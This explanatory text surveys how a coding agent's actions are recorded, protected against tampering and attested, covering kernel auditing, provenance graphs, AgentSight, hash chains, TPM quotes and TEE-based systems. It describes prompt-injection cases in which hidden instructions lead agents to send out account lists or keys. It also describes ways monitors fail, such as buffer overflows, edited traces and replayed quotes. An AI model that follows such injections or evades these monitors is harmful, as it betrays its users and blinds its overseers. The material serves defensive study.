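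## Recording what an agent did and protecting the record

If the developer's login key leaks despite the policy, an investigator has to work out what happened. The operating system can supply much of the evidence if it was recording at the time and nobody has altered the record since.

### From a system call to a stored record

Linux has a built-in recorder, Linux Audit. An administrator loads rules that select the events to record, such as this one for attempts to read the developer's private login key:

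`-a always,exit -F path=/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519 -F perm=r -k login-key`

*Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on computers with strict time limits, describes the path that a record then takes. For the test script from the earlier examples, the steps are:

1. The script calls `openat` with the key's path, and the kernel handles the call.
2. Before the kernel returns control to the script, Linux Audit compares the call with its rules. This call matches, so Linux Audit creates a record and puts it in a queue in the kernel's memory.
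3. The script continues.
4. A separate part of the kernel, `kauditd`, passes the queued records to `auditd`, a program with administrator rights, which writes them to disk.

The record shows the time, the call and whether it succeeded, the program, the process and its parent, the user account and the file. It does not contain the data the script read. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the record shows that account, and the agent's actions can be distinguished from the developer's only if the agent has a separate account.

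The script does not wait for step 4, so it can produce records faster than `auditd` stores them. Grubb's *audit_set_backlog_limit* gives the default queue length as 64 events and warns that a burst of activity can overrun it. An administrator decides in advance whether the kernel should ignore such a failure, print a warning or halt the whole machine. The same setting applies when the kernel runs out of memory, as Grubb (2013) explains in *What constitutes -f failure?* Red Hat's *VMcore analysis on "Kernel panic"* describes a computer that halted when its queue reached 8,193 events against a limit of 8,192. The more lenient settings keep the machine running but leave gaps in the record. An example in Mirantis' *The auditd events cause 'backlog limit exceeded' messages* shows 1,351,280 lost events.

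Windows has two near equivalents. The Security log records accesses that an administrator chooses to audit, while Event Tracing for Windows passes a much broader stream of events through memory buffers to subscribing programs. Event Tracing can also lose events when its buffers fill.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance system stores a graph of which processes and data contributed to what, so an investigator does not have to work out the connections from a list of events. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which builds such a graph for a whole Linux machine. CamFlow uses the same security hooks as SELinux and runs after the other security modules, so it does not record a flow of data that one of them has blocked. It writes its records to a buffer in the kernel, and a program outside the kernel collects them. CamFlow ignores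 that program's actions, because otherwise collecting each record would create another.

The graph's nodes include processes, files and network connections, and its edges show how data moved between them. Whenever data flows into an object, CamFlow creates a new version of that object. Suppose the test script writes a log file, then reads the passwords in `.env`, and finally contacts a server:

| Step | Edge in the graph |
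|---|---|
| Script writes `run.log` | script, version 1 → `run.log`, version 2 |
| Script reads `.env` | `.env`, version 1 → script, version 2 |
| Script sends data to the server | script, version 2 → connection, version 2 |

The investigator follows the edges forward from `.env` to find out where the passwords may have gone. These edges lead to the server but not to `run.log`, because the script wrote that file before it read the passwords. If the graph had a single node for the script, it would wrongly connect `.env` to `run.log`. The investigator can also follow the edges backward from the connection to find everything that could have contributed to the data sent.

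Like Tether, CamFlow treats each output of a process as depending on everything the process has read so far. In an audit, this assumption lengthens the list of possible causes but doesn't block a command.

An administrator can also tell CamFlow to record only a chosen program and whatever it interacts with, which for an agent could mean the harness and its child processes. CamFlow can also leave out some kinds of events. When Pasquier and colleagues recorded a download of Google's home page, leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the data from 12.45 to 9.98 kilobytes. The filter must keep the events an investigation will need, such as every flow out of `.env` to trace where its contents went, or every flow into a report to find out what corrupted it.

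### Data volume and lost events

In Pasquier and colleagues' tests, CamFlow added 2% to the time it took to compile the Linux kernel and 11% to Postmark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server. The highest overhead among the server programs they tested was 22%, for one Redis database operation. Some system calls slowed down more, and one that looks up a file's details took twice as long.

Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*, found that reported overhead figures can mislead. When they ran Postmark at full speed, CamFlow's overhead roughly matched what its developers had reported, but it lost about 66% of the events they counted. They had to slow their two benchmarks by factors of 8 and 16 before CamFlow captured every event. Their test may have been harsh on CamFlow, which ran in a virtual machine on a two-core processor, but an overhead figure means little without a count of lost events.

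Linux Audit lost no records in the same study because it made programs wait until it could keep up. This made Postmark about 8 times slower and a shell-script benchmark about 5 times slower. Three minutes of Postmark produced 26 gigabytes of records with Linux Audit and 41 with CamFlow. A coding agent would usually produce far less, but compiling a project or running a large test suite can cause similar bursts.

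Sekar and colleagues designed their own recorder, eAudit, to avoid these problems. Its eBPF programs store each event in a compact binary form, which makes the logs about a tenth of the size. Each processor core first collects events in its own small buffer, so the cores rarely wait for one another. eAudit's overhead was 4.5% on the benchmarks that Linux Audit had slowed so much. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) later put eAudit under a heavier load on a 36-core machine, and it lost at most 5% of the data in any of seven tests.

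Lost events are a security problem because an attacker can cause them by deliberately creating a heavy load. A recorder should at least count the events it drops. ContractWarden does, and it keeps recording separate from enforcement, so a full buffer cannot make it allow an action it would otherwise refuse. Cui and colleagues counted no dropped records in their 570 security test runs.

### AgentSight: matching model output to system calls

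A provenance graph can show that a script sent data to a server, but not that the agent was following instructions from a web page. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the agent's conversation with its model alongside kernel events. The conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight uses eBPF to read it inside the harness's process, at the library functions that encrypt and decrypt it. Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and network connections, but only for the agent and its descendant processes.

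AgentSight then uses three checks to connect the two streams. It checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether an event follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the event's arguments also appear in the response. If the model outputs `npm test` and a child of the harness starts npm with the argument `test` a moment later, all three checks succeed. If the tests leave a program running that opens the login key an hour later, only descent connects that event to the agent. If the agent asks Docker to start the program, that check fails too, because the program descends from Docker's service.

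A second language model reads the connected events and judges whether they look suspicious. In one test, an agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README file led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, which the agent followed, sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model reported a probable attack because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

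In another test, an agent kept repeating a web search with faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. A third test followed six coding agents on one project and found that they delayed one another by locking shared files. These are useful demonstrations, but the study doesn't report a detection rate over many attacks or a false alarm rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a prompt injection could mislead it as well as the agent.

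On three development tasks, Claude Code took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with AgentSight running, with an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times in each condition, and a model's response times vary, so part of this difference may be chance. AgentSight can read the conversation only if the harness uses an encryption library that AgentSight can monitor. A harness with its own encryption code would need a new probe.

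### Agent-Warden: following files after the agent has finished

AgentSight's published design does not specify how to follow data through a file to an unrelated program that reads it later. Agent-Warden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent-Warden*, concentrates on that problem. It gives the agent's process a mark and spreads the mark by four rules:

| Event | What receives the mark |
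|---|---|
| A marked process starts another process | The new process |
| A marked process writes to a file | The file |
| A process reads a marked file | The reading process |
| A marked process ends | Its parent process |

If m(x) is 1 when object x is marked and 0 otherwise, each event that connects u to v changes m(v) to m(v) OR m(u). These events can therefore spread a mark but never remove one. Agent-Warden updates marks only after an operation succeeds, and it attaches a file's mark to the inode so that renaming the file does not remove the mark.

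In the main experiment, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, a monitoring script already running on the machine read the file and wrote to its own log. Agent-Warden connected all these steps. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, did not record the later ones because nobody had set up the monitoring script to report to it.

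Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times for each combination of two Agent-Warden versions and two kinds of processor, and the graph was complete in all 120 runs. This shows that the system is reliable in one scenario, which its makers designed around its rules. On a workload of short processes and file operations, the average overhead was between 0.2% and 3.5%.

The fourth rule links a parent process to everything its children did, even if the parent never used their results. In ContractWarden, which has several of the same authors, a restricted child by contrast does not pass its restriction to its parent on exit, and one of the tests checks this. The difference makes sense because an unnecessary restriction can stop an agent's work, which is worse than making an investigator spend some time on an unnecessary mark in a log.

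Agent-Warden cannot follow data through memory-mapped files or io_uring, the fast input-output interface that Tether blocks. It also leaves pipes, sockets and network connections for future versions. A file's mark exists only in memory, so it disappears when the machine restarts and sometimes when memory runs short. If another program reads an agent's file the next day, the file may therefore look unconnected to the agent.

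### Effects without reasons, and reasons without effects

Most harnesses also keep a trace of their own, with the user's request, the text the model read, the model's output and the results of its tool calls. For a single run of `npm test` that leaks a key, the two records would answer different questions:

| Question | Agent's own trace | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer ask for? | Yes | No |
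| What had the model read beforehand? | Yes | File names and addresses at most |
| What reason did the model give? | Yes, if it gave one | No |
| Which programs did `npm test` start? | Only those named in its output | Yes |
| Which process opened the login key? | Only if the output mentions it | Yes |
| What did that process send? | Only if the output mentions it | The destination, but not the encrypted contents |

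The kernel record doesn't show why an agent acted, because system calls don't include reasons. The harness receives only what a command prints, so the agent's trace shows few of the command's effects. For example, if a test script prints "all tests passed" and silently sends out a secret key, its entry in the trace looks ordinary.

The reason in the trace may also be unreliable, because the model writes it and can give a harmless explanation for a harmful command without the system checking whether the two match. An agent that can write to its own trace can also alter it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that monitoring records are only as trustworthy as the environment that generates them, and that even an accurate record of actions cannot establish whether the intent behind them was legitimate.

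An investigator can still learn a lot by comparing the kernel's record with the trace of tool calls. If the kernel recorded a connection that no tool call explains, either a program went beyond the model's instructions or somebody removed part of the trace. CamFlow offers one way to combine the two records. It lets a program write log messages to a special file and attaches each message to the version of the process that wrote it. A harness could record its tool calls this way. The combined record would hold private prompts and perhaps passwords, so it would need protection from unauthorized reading as well as tampering.

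Comparison is harder when an agent passes work to another company's agent, because the two companies need records that refer to the same request in a compatible way. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for this.

### Hash chains

File permissions normally prevent a process without administrator rights from changing the log that `auditd` writes. They don't protect the log once an attacker has those rights, or if the developer has let the agent run commands as administrator. Several cryptographic methods can at least make changes detectable.

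The simplest is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function H turns any text into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. Each log entry's hash covers both the new event eᵢ and the previous hash, where ‖ means joining two texts:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

In the following example, h₀ is a fixed starting value and the hashes are invented and shortened. An attacker replaces the second event to hide that the script read the login key:

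| Entry | Original event | Original hash | Event after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Script opens `package.json` | 7c2e | Script opens `package.json` | 7c2e |
| 2 | Script opens the login key | b914 | Script opens `README.md` | e1f0 |
| 3 | Script connects to a server | 05da | Script connects to a server | 48b7 |

The third event has not changed, but its hash has, because it covers the hash of the second entry. An auditor who kept a copy of the original last hash, 05da, can detect the change by comparing it with the new one, 48b7. Without that copy, the auditor would see a consistent chain if the attacker replaced all the later hashes along with the event. The chain thus reduces the problem of protecting a long log to protecting one short value, which must be kept where the attacker cannot reach it.

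### Keys that the machine forgets

A machine can sign each entry with a secret key so that an attacker cannot simply recompute the hashes, but an attacker with administrator rights could find the key in memory. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this for entries made before the attack by replacing the key after every entry. In simplified form, the machine computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without the key, and then derives the next key with a one-way function F:

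tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, eᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)

The machine then erases kᵢ. A trusted auditor has a copy of the first key, k₁, and can derive all the others to check the log. An attacker who takes over the machine after the third entry and finds k₄ can compute every later key, and so can write any future entry. But altering the second entry requires k₂, and the attacker would have to reverse the one-way function to get it from k₄. Cryptographers call this property forward security. Schneier and Kelsey's method also encrypts old entries so that the attacker cannot read them, which would be valuable for a log that contains an agent's prompts.

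Separate tags do not prevent an attacker from cutting off the end of the log, since the tags on the remaining entries are still correct. Nitro, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, therefore combines the tags into a running total:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ XOR MAC(kᵢ, eᵢ)

XOR is an operation on bits that cancels itself when applied twice. To remove the third entry without detection, an attacker would have to cancel its tag from the total, which requires the erased key k₃. Nitro saves the total periodically so that an auditor can find roughly where a change begins. It encrypts the saved totals because an attacker could otherwise restore an old one and delete every entry after it.

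The kernel has to compute a tag before it returns from a system call, so tagging must be fast. Nitro gives each processor core its own key and total, which lets the cores sign entries at the same time. In seven stress tests, it lost at most 2.2% of the log data. QuickLog2, an earlier system that added signatures to Linux Audit, lost 31% in the test that compiled the Linux kernel and at least 90% in each of the other six.

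These losses also make tampering harder to recognise. With a hash chain or a running total, an entry the machine dropped under load has the same effect as one an attacker deleted. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar present WinSeal, an extension of eAudit that numbers every entry and derives each entry's key from its number. An auditor can still verify the entries after a gap, and can tell from the missing number that an entry is gone, but not why.

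### Trees with short proofs

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the chain from that entry to the last hash. This is impractical when a customer wants proof about one action in a log with a million entries, most of which concern other people. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F together gives G, and hashing C and G together gives the tree head, H.

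Suppose a company wants to prove that the third record is in the log. It gives the customer the record and the hashes F and C. The customer hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G to get H. If the result matches the tree head the customer already holds, the record is in the log. The proof takes two extra hashes for a log of four records and about 20 for a log of a million, because the number grows with the logarithm of the log's length.

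Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree for a log whose operator nobody trusts. Auditors can demand that the operator prove that a particular event is still in the log, and that the current log extends the one they saw earlier, with nothing removed or rewritten. The auditors also need to compare the tree heads they have received, since a dishonest operator could otherwise keep a different log for each of them.

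Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. That rate of new events would be more than enough for an agent's tool calls but not for its system calls, which can reach tens of thousands a second during a build. A company could add one hash to the tree for each batch of system calls, but it would then have no proof for an incomplete batch.

### The time before a record is safe

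None of these methods ensures that an entry is true. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey warns that cryptographic logs work only if the machine records events accurately in the first place. An attacker who controls the kernel can sign false events with the current key or stop recording some events, and the signatures will still be valid.

Earlier entries can also be lost if they exist only on the attacked machine. The owner can use a signature to detect that entries were deleted, but not to recover them. Mishra and Sekar point out that the owner must then assume the worst about every file and program on the machine, because nothing shows which ones the attacker used. They see deterrence as the main benefit of detection, since an attacker may prefer leaving traces that people might overlook to causing an alarm that they will certainly notice.

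Sending records to another computer protects them from an attacker on the original machine, but only after they have left it. Sekar and colleagues found tens to hundreds of thousands of records still in memory when they stopped a benchmark under Linux Audit, CamFlow or sysdig, another widely used recorder. With eAudit, records were delayed by close to 100 milliseconds on a busy machine. Mishra and Sekar tested public exploits for three recent Linux flaws, which all gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds, so an attacker could erase evidence of the break-in before it left the machine.

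They also found that eAudit's delay could grow to several seconds on a quiet machine, where its buffers took longer to fill. Coding agents alternate between short bursts of commands and long waits for the model, so the last few events before each wait could stay in memory throughout that wait.

### Remote servers and protected hardware

WinSeal empties the buffers sooner and sends each record over an encrypted connection to a server that lets the machine add records but never change or delete them. This cut the average delay to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, and no delay reached 10. The overhead, including eAudit's own, was 9.5% on demanding benchmarks, or 15% with signatures. Companies already use simpler versions of this approach. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes a replacement for `auditd` that the company built partly to send records off each machine immediately.

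A remote server is useful only while the machine can reach it. Many coding agents run on laptops, where records pile up whenever the connection drops. Mishra and Sekar recommend signatures for such machines, so that the owner can at least detect changes made to the log before it reaches the server.

Special hardware can protect the records locally. HardLog sends them to a separate storage device that accepts new entries but does not allow existing ones to be changed. For the most critical events, the system call waits until the device has stored the record. Records of all other events arrive within 15 milliseconds. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier protected recorders were too slow to capture most of an attack's events. Their system, OmniLog, keeps the logging code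 in a trusted execution environment, a processor-protected area that the rest of the operating system should be unable to alter. Both designs need hardware that many machines lack, and HardLog also needs a modified kernel.

Even if the log is well protected, someone who replaced the recorder before the machine started could send the remote server a complete, correctly signed but false history. Pasquier and colleagues therefore suggest combining CamFlow with a hardware security chip, which would let an outsider check that the machine had started the expected kernel and recorder.

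## Proving which system, policy and agent were running

To check an agent's machine before giving the agent a database password, a company relies on hashes that the machine took of each piece of software before running it. Those hashes are useful only if software that runs later cannot rewrite them.

### Measured boot

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration. When a computer starts, a small built-in program hashes the next piece of startup software, sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and only then runs that software. Each component does the same for the one after it, up to the kernel. The TPM is a security component, often a separate chip, with its own keys and a set of registers. A program cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement m, and the TPM then calculates

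R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

which is the same calculation as in a hash-chained log. The startup registers return to their initial value only when the machine restarts.

A toy function shows the effect with small numbers. Let the new value be the remainder when 7 × R_old + m is divided by 101. The approved bootloader has the measurement 58, and an attacker's altered version has the measurement 70:

| Component | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
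|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Firmware | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Bootloader | 58 | 17 | 70 | 29 |
| Kernel | 41 | 59 | 41 | 42 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 59 to 42. With this toy function, the altered bootloader could restore 59 by reporting 58 as the kernel's measurement. Real TPMs use functions such as SHA-256, where nobody can feasibly find a measurement that produces a chosen result. The altered bootloader also cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware sent that measurement to the TPM before the bootloader started.

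The TPM does not examine software itself. Another component has to supply the values, as *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) points out. The verifier must therefore trust the first program in the chain, which nothing has measured. Measured boot also doesn't stop an altered kernel from running. Secure boot, a separate mechanism, does this by refusing software without an approved signature.

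### The quote and the fresh challenge

To check the registers remotely, the company's server sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The TPM signs a hash of the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the TPM. This signed statement is called a quote. The server checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the register values with the ones it expects. A second key, which the TPM's maker has certified, shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.

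Without the nonce, an attacker could save a quote from Monday, replace the kernel on Tuesday, and send Monday's quote on Wednesday. The nonce prevents this only if the verifier checks it. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, tested Veraison, an open-source program that checks attestation evidence. For one type of TPM evidence, Veraison issued a nonce and repeated it in its result, but never compared it with the nonce in the quote, so a replayed quote passed. When Sokolov added the comparison, Veraison rejected the same quote.

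Sokolov also read the code for four other types of evidence. The other TPM type had the same gap, while the three types for other hardware included the check. Sokolov reported the problem to the project, and a contributor proposed a change that makes the quote's nonce available for comparison. A maintainer approved the change, but it did not include the policy that compares the nonce.

### Who checks and who decides

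The document by Birkholz and colleagues is RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards, published as an informational guide. It gives common names to the parties in an attestation:

| Role | Task | In the password example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The agent's machine, with its TPM |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | The company's attestation service |
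| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The server that holds the password |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The TPM's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The Linux distributor or the company's IT department |

One organisation can fill several roles, but separating the verifier from the relying party is useful because the password server then does not need the hash of every kernel version. It receives a result from the verifier, such as "genuine but out of date", and applies its own policy, which might allow a read-only password but not a full one.

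The evidence can take two routes. In the passport model, the machine gets a result from the verifier and shows it to each service it wants to use. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the service, which asks the verifier to check it. The passport model saves work for an agent that contacts many services, but each service must decide how old a result it will accept.

### Measuring files after startup

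Measured boot ends at the kernel, and an agent's harness and policy start later. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends the measurements to files. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, its measurement feature works as follows:

1. The first entry in IMA's log is a hash of the TPM's startup registers, which links the log to the boot.
2. When a program opens or runs a file, IMA checks whether its policy covers that file.
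3. If so, IMA hashes the contents.
4. If it has not recorded that hash before, it adds an entry to the log and extends a TPM register, usually number 10.

The machine sends the log with the quote. The verifier recalculates the register value from the log, entry by entry, until it matches the quoted one, as the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes. The log forms a hash chain whose latest value is in the TPM, so an attacker cannot change or delete an entry without causing a mismatch.

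The Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* (2008) describes rules that select which files IMA measures. In the `npm test` example, a policy that covers only executable programs and libraries would record Node, the program that runs JavaScript, but not the test script, which Node reads as data. An administrator could add a rule for files that programs read, but a coding agent keeps writing new scripts, and nobody can approve their hashes in advance. So IMA is better suited to the parts that should stay the same, such as the harness, the policy files and the service that loads them.

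IMA can also enforce a list of approved files. Its appraisal feature compares a file's hash or signature with a stored value and denies access if they don't match. This needs no TPM or outside verifier. However, appraisal ignores file names, so the delete command `rm` could be a renamed copy of another approved program. The measurement log records the name, so a verifier could notice the substitution.

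Keylime, an open-source system that Schear and colleagues presented in 2016, automates these checks for many machines. It requests a quote from each machine at regular intervals and compares the registers and the IMA log with approved values. If a machine loads an unapproved program, Keylime can alert other systems so they stop trusting the machine's credentials. This speeds up the response to a bad measurement, but it doesn't help against an attack that produces no bad measurement.

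### Why a correct quote can come from a compromised machine

Suppose the agent's machine starts the approved kernel and policy at nine o'clock. At ten, an attacker exploits a flaw in that kernel and changes the policy in memory. At eleven, the company sends a fresh nonce. The TPM returns a valid quote with the approved register values, because nothing has extended those registers since the attack. The nonce proves that the quote is recent, but the measurements in it date from nine o'clock, before the attack.

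IMA's documentation excludes attacks that alter memory after a file's first access. If an attacker has to load a new program before gaining control, IMA may record it, and the attacker cannot remove that entry from the TPM's register. But an attacker who already controls the kernel can stop IMA from measuring anything else. openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* warns that its extended version of IMA depends on other mechanisms to protect kernel memory.

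A company can limit the damage by issuing passwords that expire quickly and by restarting machines often, which clears changes that exist only in memory. It should also remove a kernel version from the approved list once somebody finds a serious flaw in it. Otherwise, a machine with an accurate quote will still be approved while running a kernel that attackers know how to break into.

### How a TEE differs

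A TPM does not stop the machine's administrator from reading an agent's data or altering its programs while they run. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor-protected area in which OmniLog keeps its logging code, should prevent both. Depending on its type, a TEE holds a single program or a whole virtual machine. The processor measures what is initially loaded into the TEE and signs a report with a key that the processor's maker has certified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the maker's attestation service.

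TEEs are useful for an agent that runs on somebody else's computer, because the customer does not have to trust the host's kernel or the cloud company's administrators. They do much less for a developer who wants protection from an agent on a laptop, because a TEE shields the code inside from the host but does not limit what that code does. A hijacked agent in a TEE can still send out any password it holds. The software in the TEE therefore needs its own policy enforcement, and the measurement has to cover that enforcement too.

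### Binding an action record to a quote

A harness can sign a record of every action, but the signature shows only which key signed the record. If someone replaces the model or switches off a safety filter, the harness can still produce correctly signed records. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes binding each record to a TPM quote.

The record lists the action, who authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The verifier supplies a nonce, and the machine requests a quote that covers the nonce, a hash of the outcome, and registers that describe the startup software and the model. Sokolov tested four cases:

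| Case | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approved state | Nothing | Attested |
| Different model | The register for the model received another hash | Contested |
| Replay | An old quote answered a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A valid quote accompanied a different outcome | Rejected |

All four verdicts were as intended, but the TPM was a software emulator on an ordinary workstation. Anyone who controls such a workstation could take the emulator's keys and sign a false quote, so the experiment shows that the protocol works but doesn't show that the evidence is trustworthy. The "model" was only an invented hash, and the action record was synthetic.

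In the study that revealed the missing nonce check, Sokolov replaced the simple test verifier with Veraison but kept the emulated TPM. This version stored the outcome's hash in a register. Veraison accepted the original quote and rejected both a changed outcome and a quote with one altered byte. However, Veraison's expected values already included the correct outcome. With a real agent, nobody knows the outcome in advance, so a verifier would have to calculate the expected register value from the record it receives.

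A hardware TPM would still sign whatever hash the harness gave it. An attacker who took over the harness after startup could submit a false outcome while the registers still matched. A reviewer usually can't check the outcome by running the model again, because most models choose their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that even with the random choices fixed, parallel hardware can round numbers differently.

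### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system for customers who do not trust the company that hosts their agents. Omega puts the agents, the model and the policy enforcement in one confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a complete virtual machine. It also uses a graphics processor with a similar protected mode, because models usually run on graphics processors, whose memory an ordinary TEE does not protect.

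The design has three privilege levels inside the virtual machine. A small monitor with a virtual TPM runs at the highest level. At the middle level, a program checks every message from an agent to a tool or another agent against the policy, and keeps a tamper-evident log. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and cannot change the levels above.

A customer receives evidence in two stages:

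1. Before sending any data, the customer sends a nonce and receives a signed report on the monitor, the platform software and the graphics processor. The report also covers an encryption key, so the customer can make sure that later requests reach only the system that the report describes.
2. After each task, Omega measures the input, the customer's policy and the result. It combines these with stored measurements of the agent's code, the model and the agent provider's policy, and returns a new report with the answer.

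Storing the measurements saves time. In the tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while attesting a task's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that any report that passes verification comes from a genuine Omega system that computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works correctly.

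Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on five kinds of prompt-injection attack, such as tricking an agent into emailing private keys. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks of each kind succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. But they wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop, and one of the five policies relied on a user to refuse the action. The agent also did not always get back to its task after an attack was blocked. With the malicious text present and the policy on, the best of three models made the correct tool call for 81% of requests, compared with 99% without an attack.

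The evaluation has a larger gap, because Bodea and colleagues ran the prototype without the measured startup and had not yet separated its privilege levels. Nothing in the tested system therefore isolated the policy checker from the agents as the design requires. They estimated that the missing separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but they did not test whether it would withstand an attack. The design also does not cover side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, or physical attacks on the hardware. It assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured once Omega has accepted it.

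### Proof-of-Guardrail

Many agents are available only as online services, and their developers may not want to reveal how they work. A developer can say that they use a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for harmful or false material, but users cannot verify this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to keep the agent secret and still prove that a particular guardrail ran.

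The developer places an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program in a TEE, which measures them. The private agent is loaded into the TEE afterwards, so the measurement does not cover it. For a request x and a response r, the wrapper obtains a signed document containing the measurement and Hash(x, r). The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the document. The user also checks the hash, which prevents the developer from attaching the document to another response.

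Jin and colleagues implemented this for OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud. Users detected all 10 attempts to run a modified guardrail, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered responses. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer with the TEE, and each signed document took another tenth of a second. The TEE needed a server that cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times the price of a typical server that could run OpenClaw without a TEE (about 1 cent).

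A valid document does not mean that the response is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, recognised only 54% of unsafe examples. The developer can also study the public guardrail to find inputs that get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part to text prompts. They warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

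The agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers. The measured code fixed which service to call, but the TEE could not show which model that service used. Users also have to trust Amazon, which hosts the machine and signs the evidence.

### AEGIS

Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail measure software, whereas AEGIS collects evidence about what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which was designed for large shared research computers. For example, an agent may have permission to analyse one project's genetic data. Hidden instructions in a data file could lead it to open another project's folder, which the user's account can also read.

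Each agent gets a profile that lists its permitted folders, network addresses and tools, and its limits on time, memory and data volume. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or let a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS ties the signed profile to the job's number in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser profile.

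On each machine, eBPF programs record file access, network use and new programs. A collector signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier once a second. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads shortly afterwards. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and withdraws its credentials.

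AEGIS detected each of four kinds of attack in all three trials, after about half a second. The delay was half the reporting interval because the attacks began in the middle of an interval. By then, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is a negligible part of a research dataset but enough to hold a password or a short private key. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The monitoring added 24% to the running time of tests that only opened files and 28% to that of tests that only read them.

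In a simulated version of the test, the profile's limits and the checks across agents caught three of the four attacks, and AEGIS needed a list of known injection patterns to catch the fourth. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions in six simulated workflows, but that sample is so small that the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action.

AEGIS relies on the kernel, the collector and the scheduler being trustworthy. An attacker with full control of a machine could make the collector sign false evidence of harmless behaviour. An administrator could use measured boot and IMA to check that the machine started the right kernel and collector, but this would not detect an attacker who took control later. Li, Niu and colleagues also acknowledge that AEGIS accepts any action that a loose profile allows.

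### Four statements and the evidence for each

The word "attested" can refer to very different statements about an agent, and evidence for one may say little about another:

| Statement | Evidence that supports it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| This code was loaded | A TPM quote with the IMA log, or a TEE report | An attacker changed the code in memory afterwards |
| This policy was active | Measurements of the policy and of the program that must load it before work begins | A privileged program replaced the policy later |
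| This model produced the output | Measurements of the model and the output from the same TEE | The model ran on an outside server |
| The behaviour was acceptable | A protected record of actions, compared with the authorised job | Permitted actions had a harmful result |

A measurement of a policy file does not prove that the kernel enforced the policy. One approach is ContractWarden, which installs a task's policy in the kernel and reads it back before letting the task start. If the machine also measured ContractWarden's software, a verifier would have good evidence that the policy was active when the task began.

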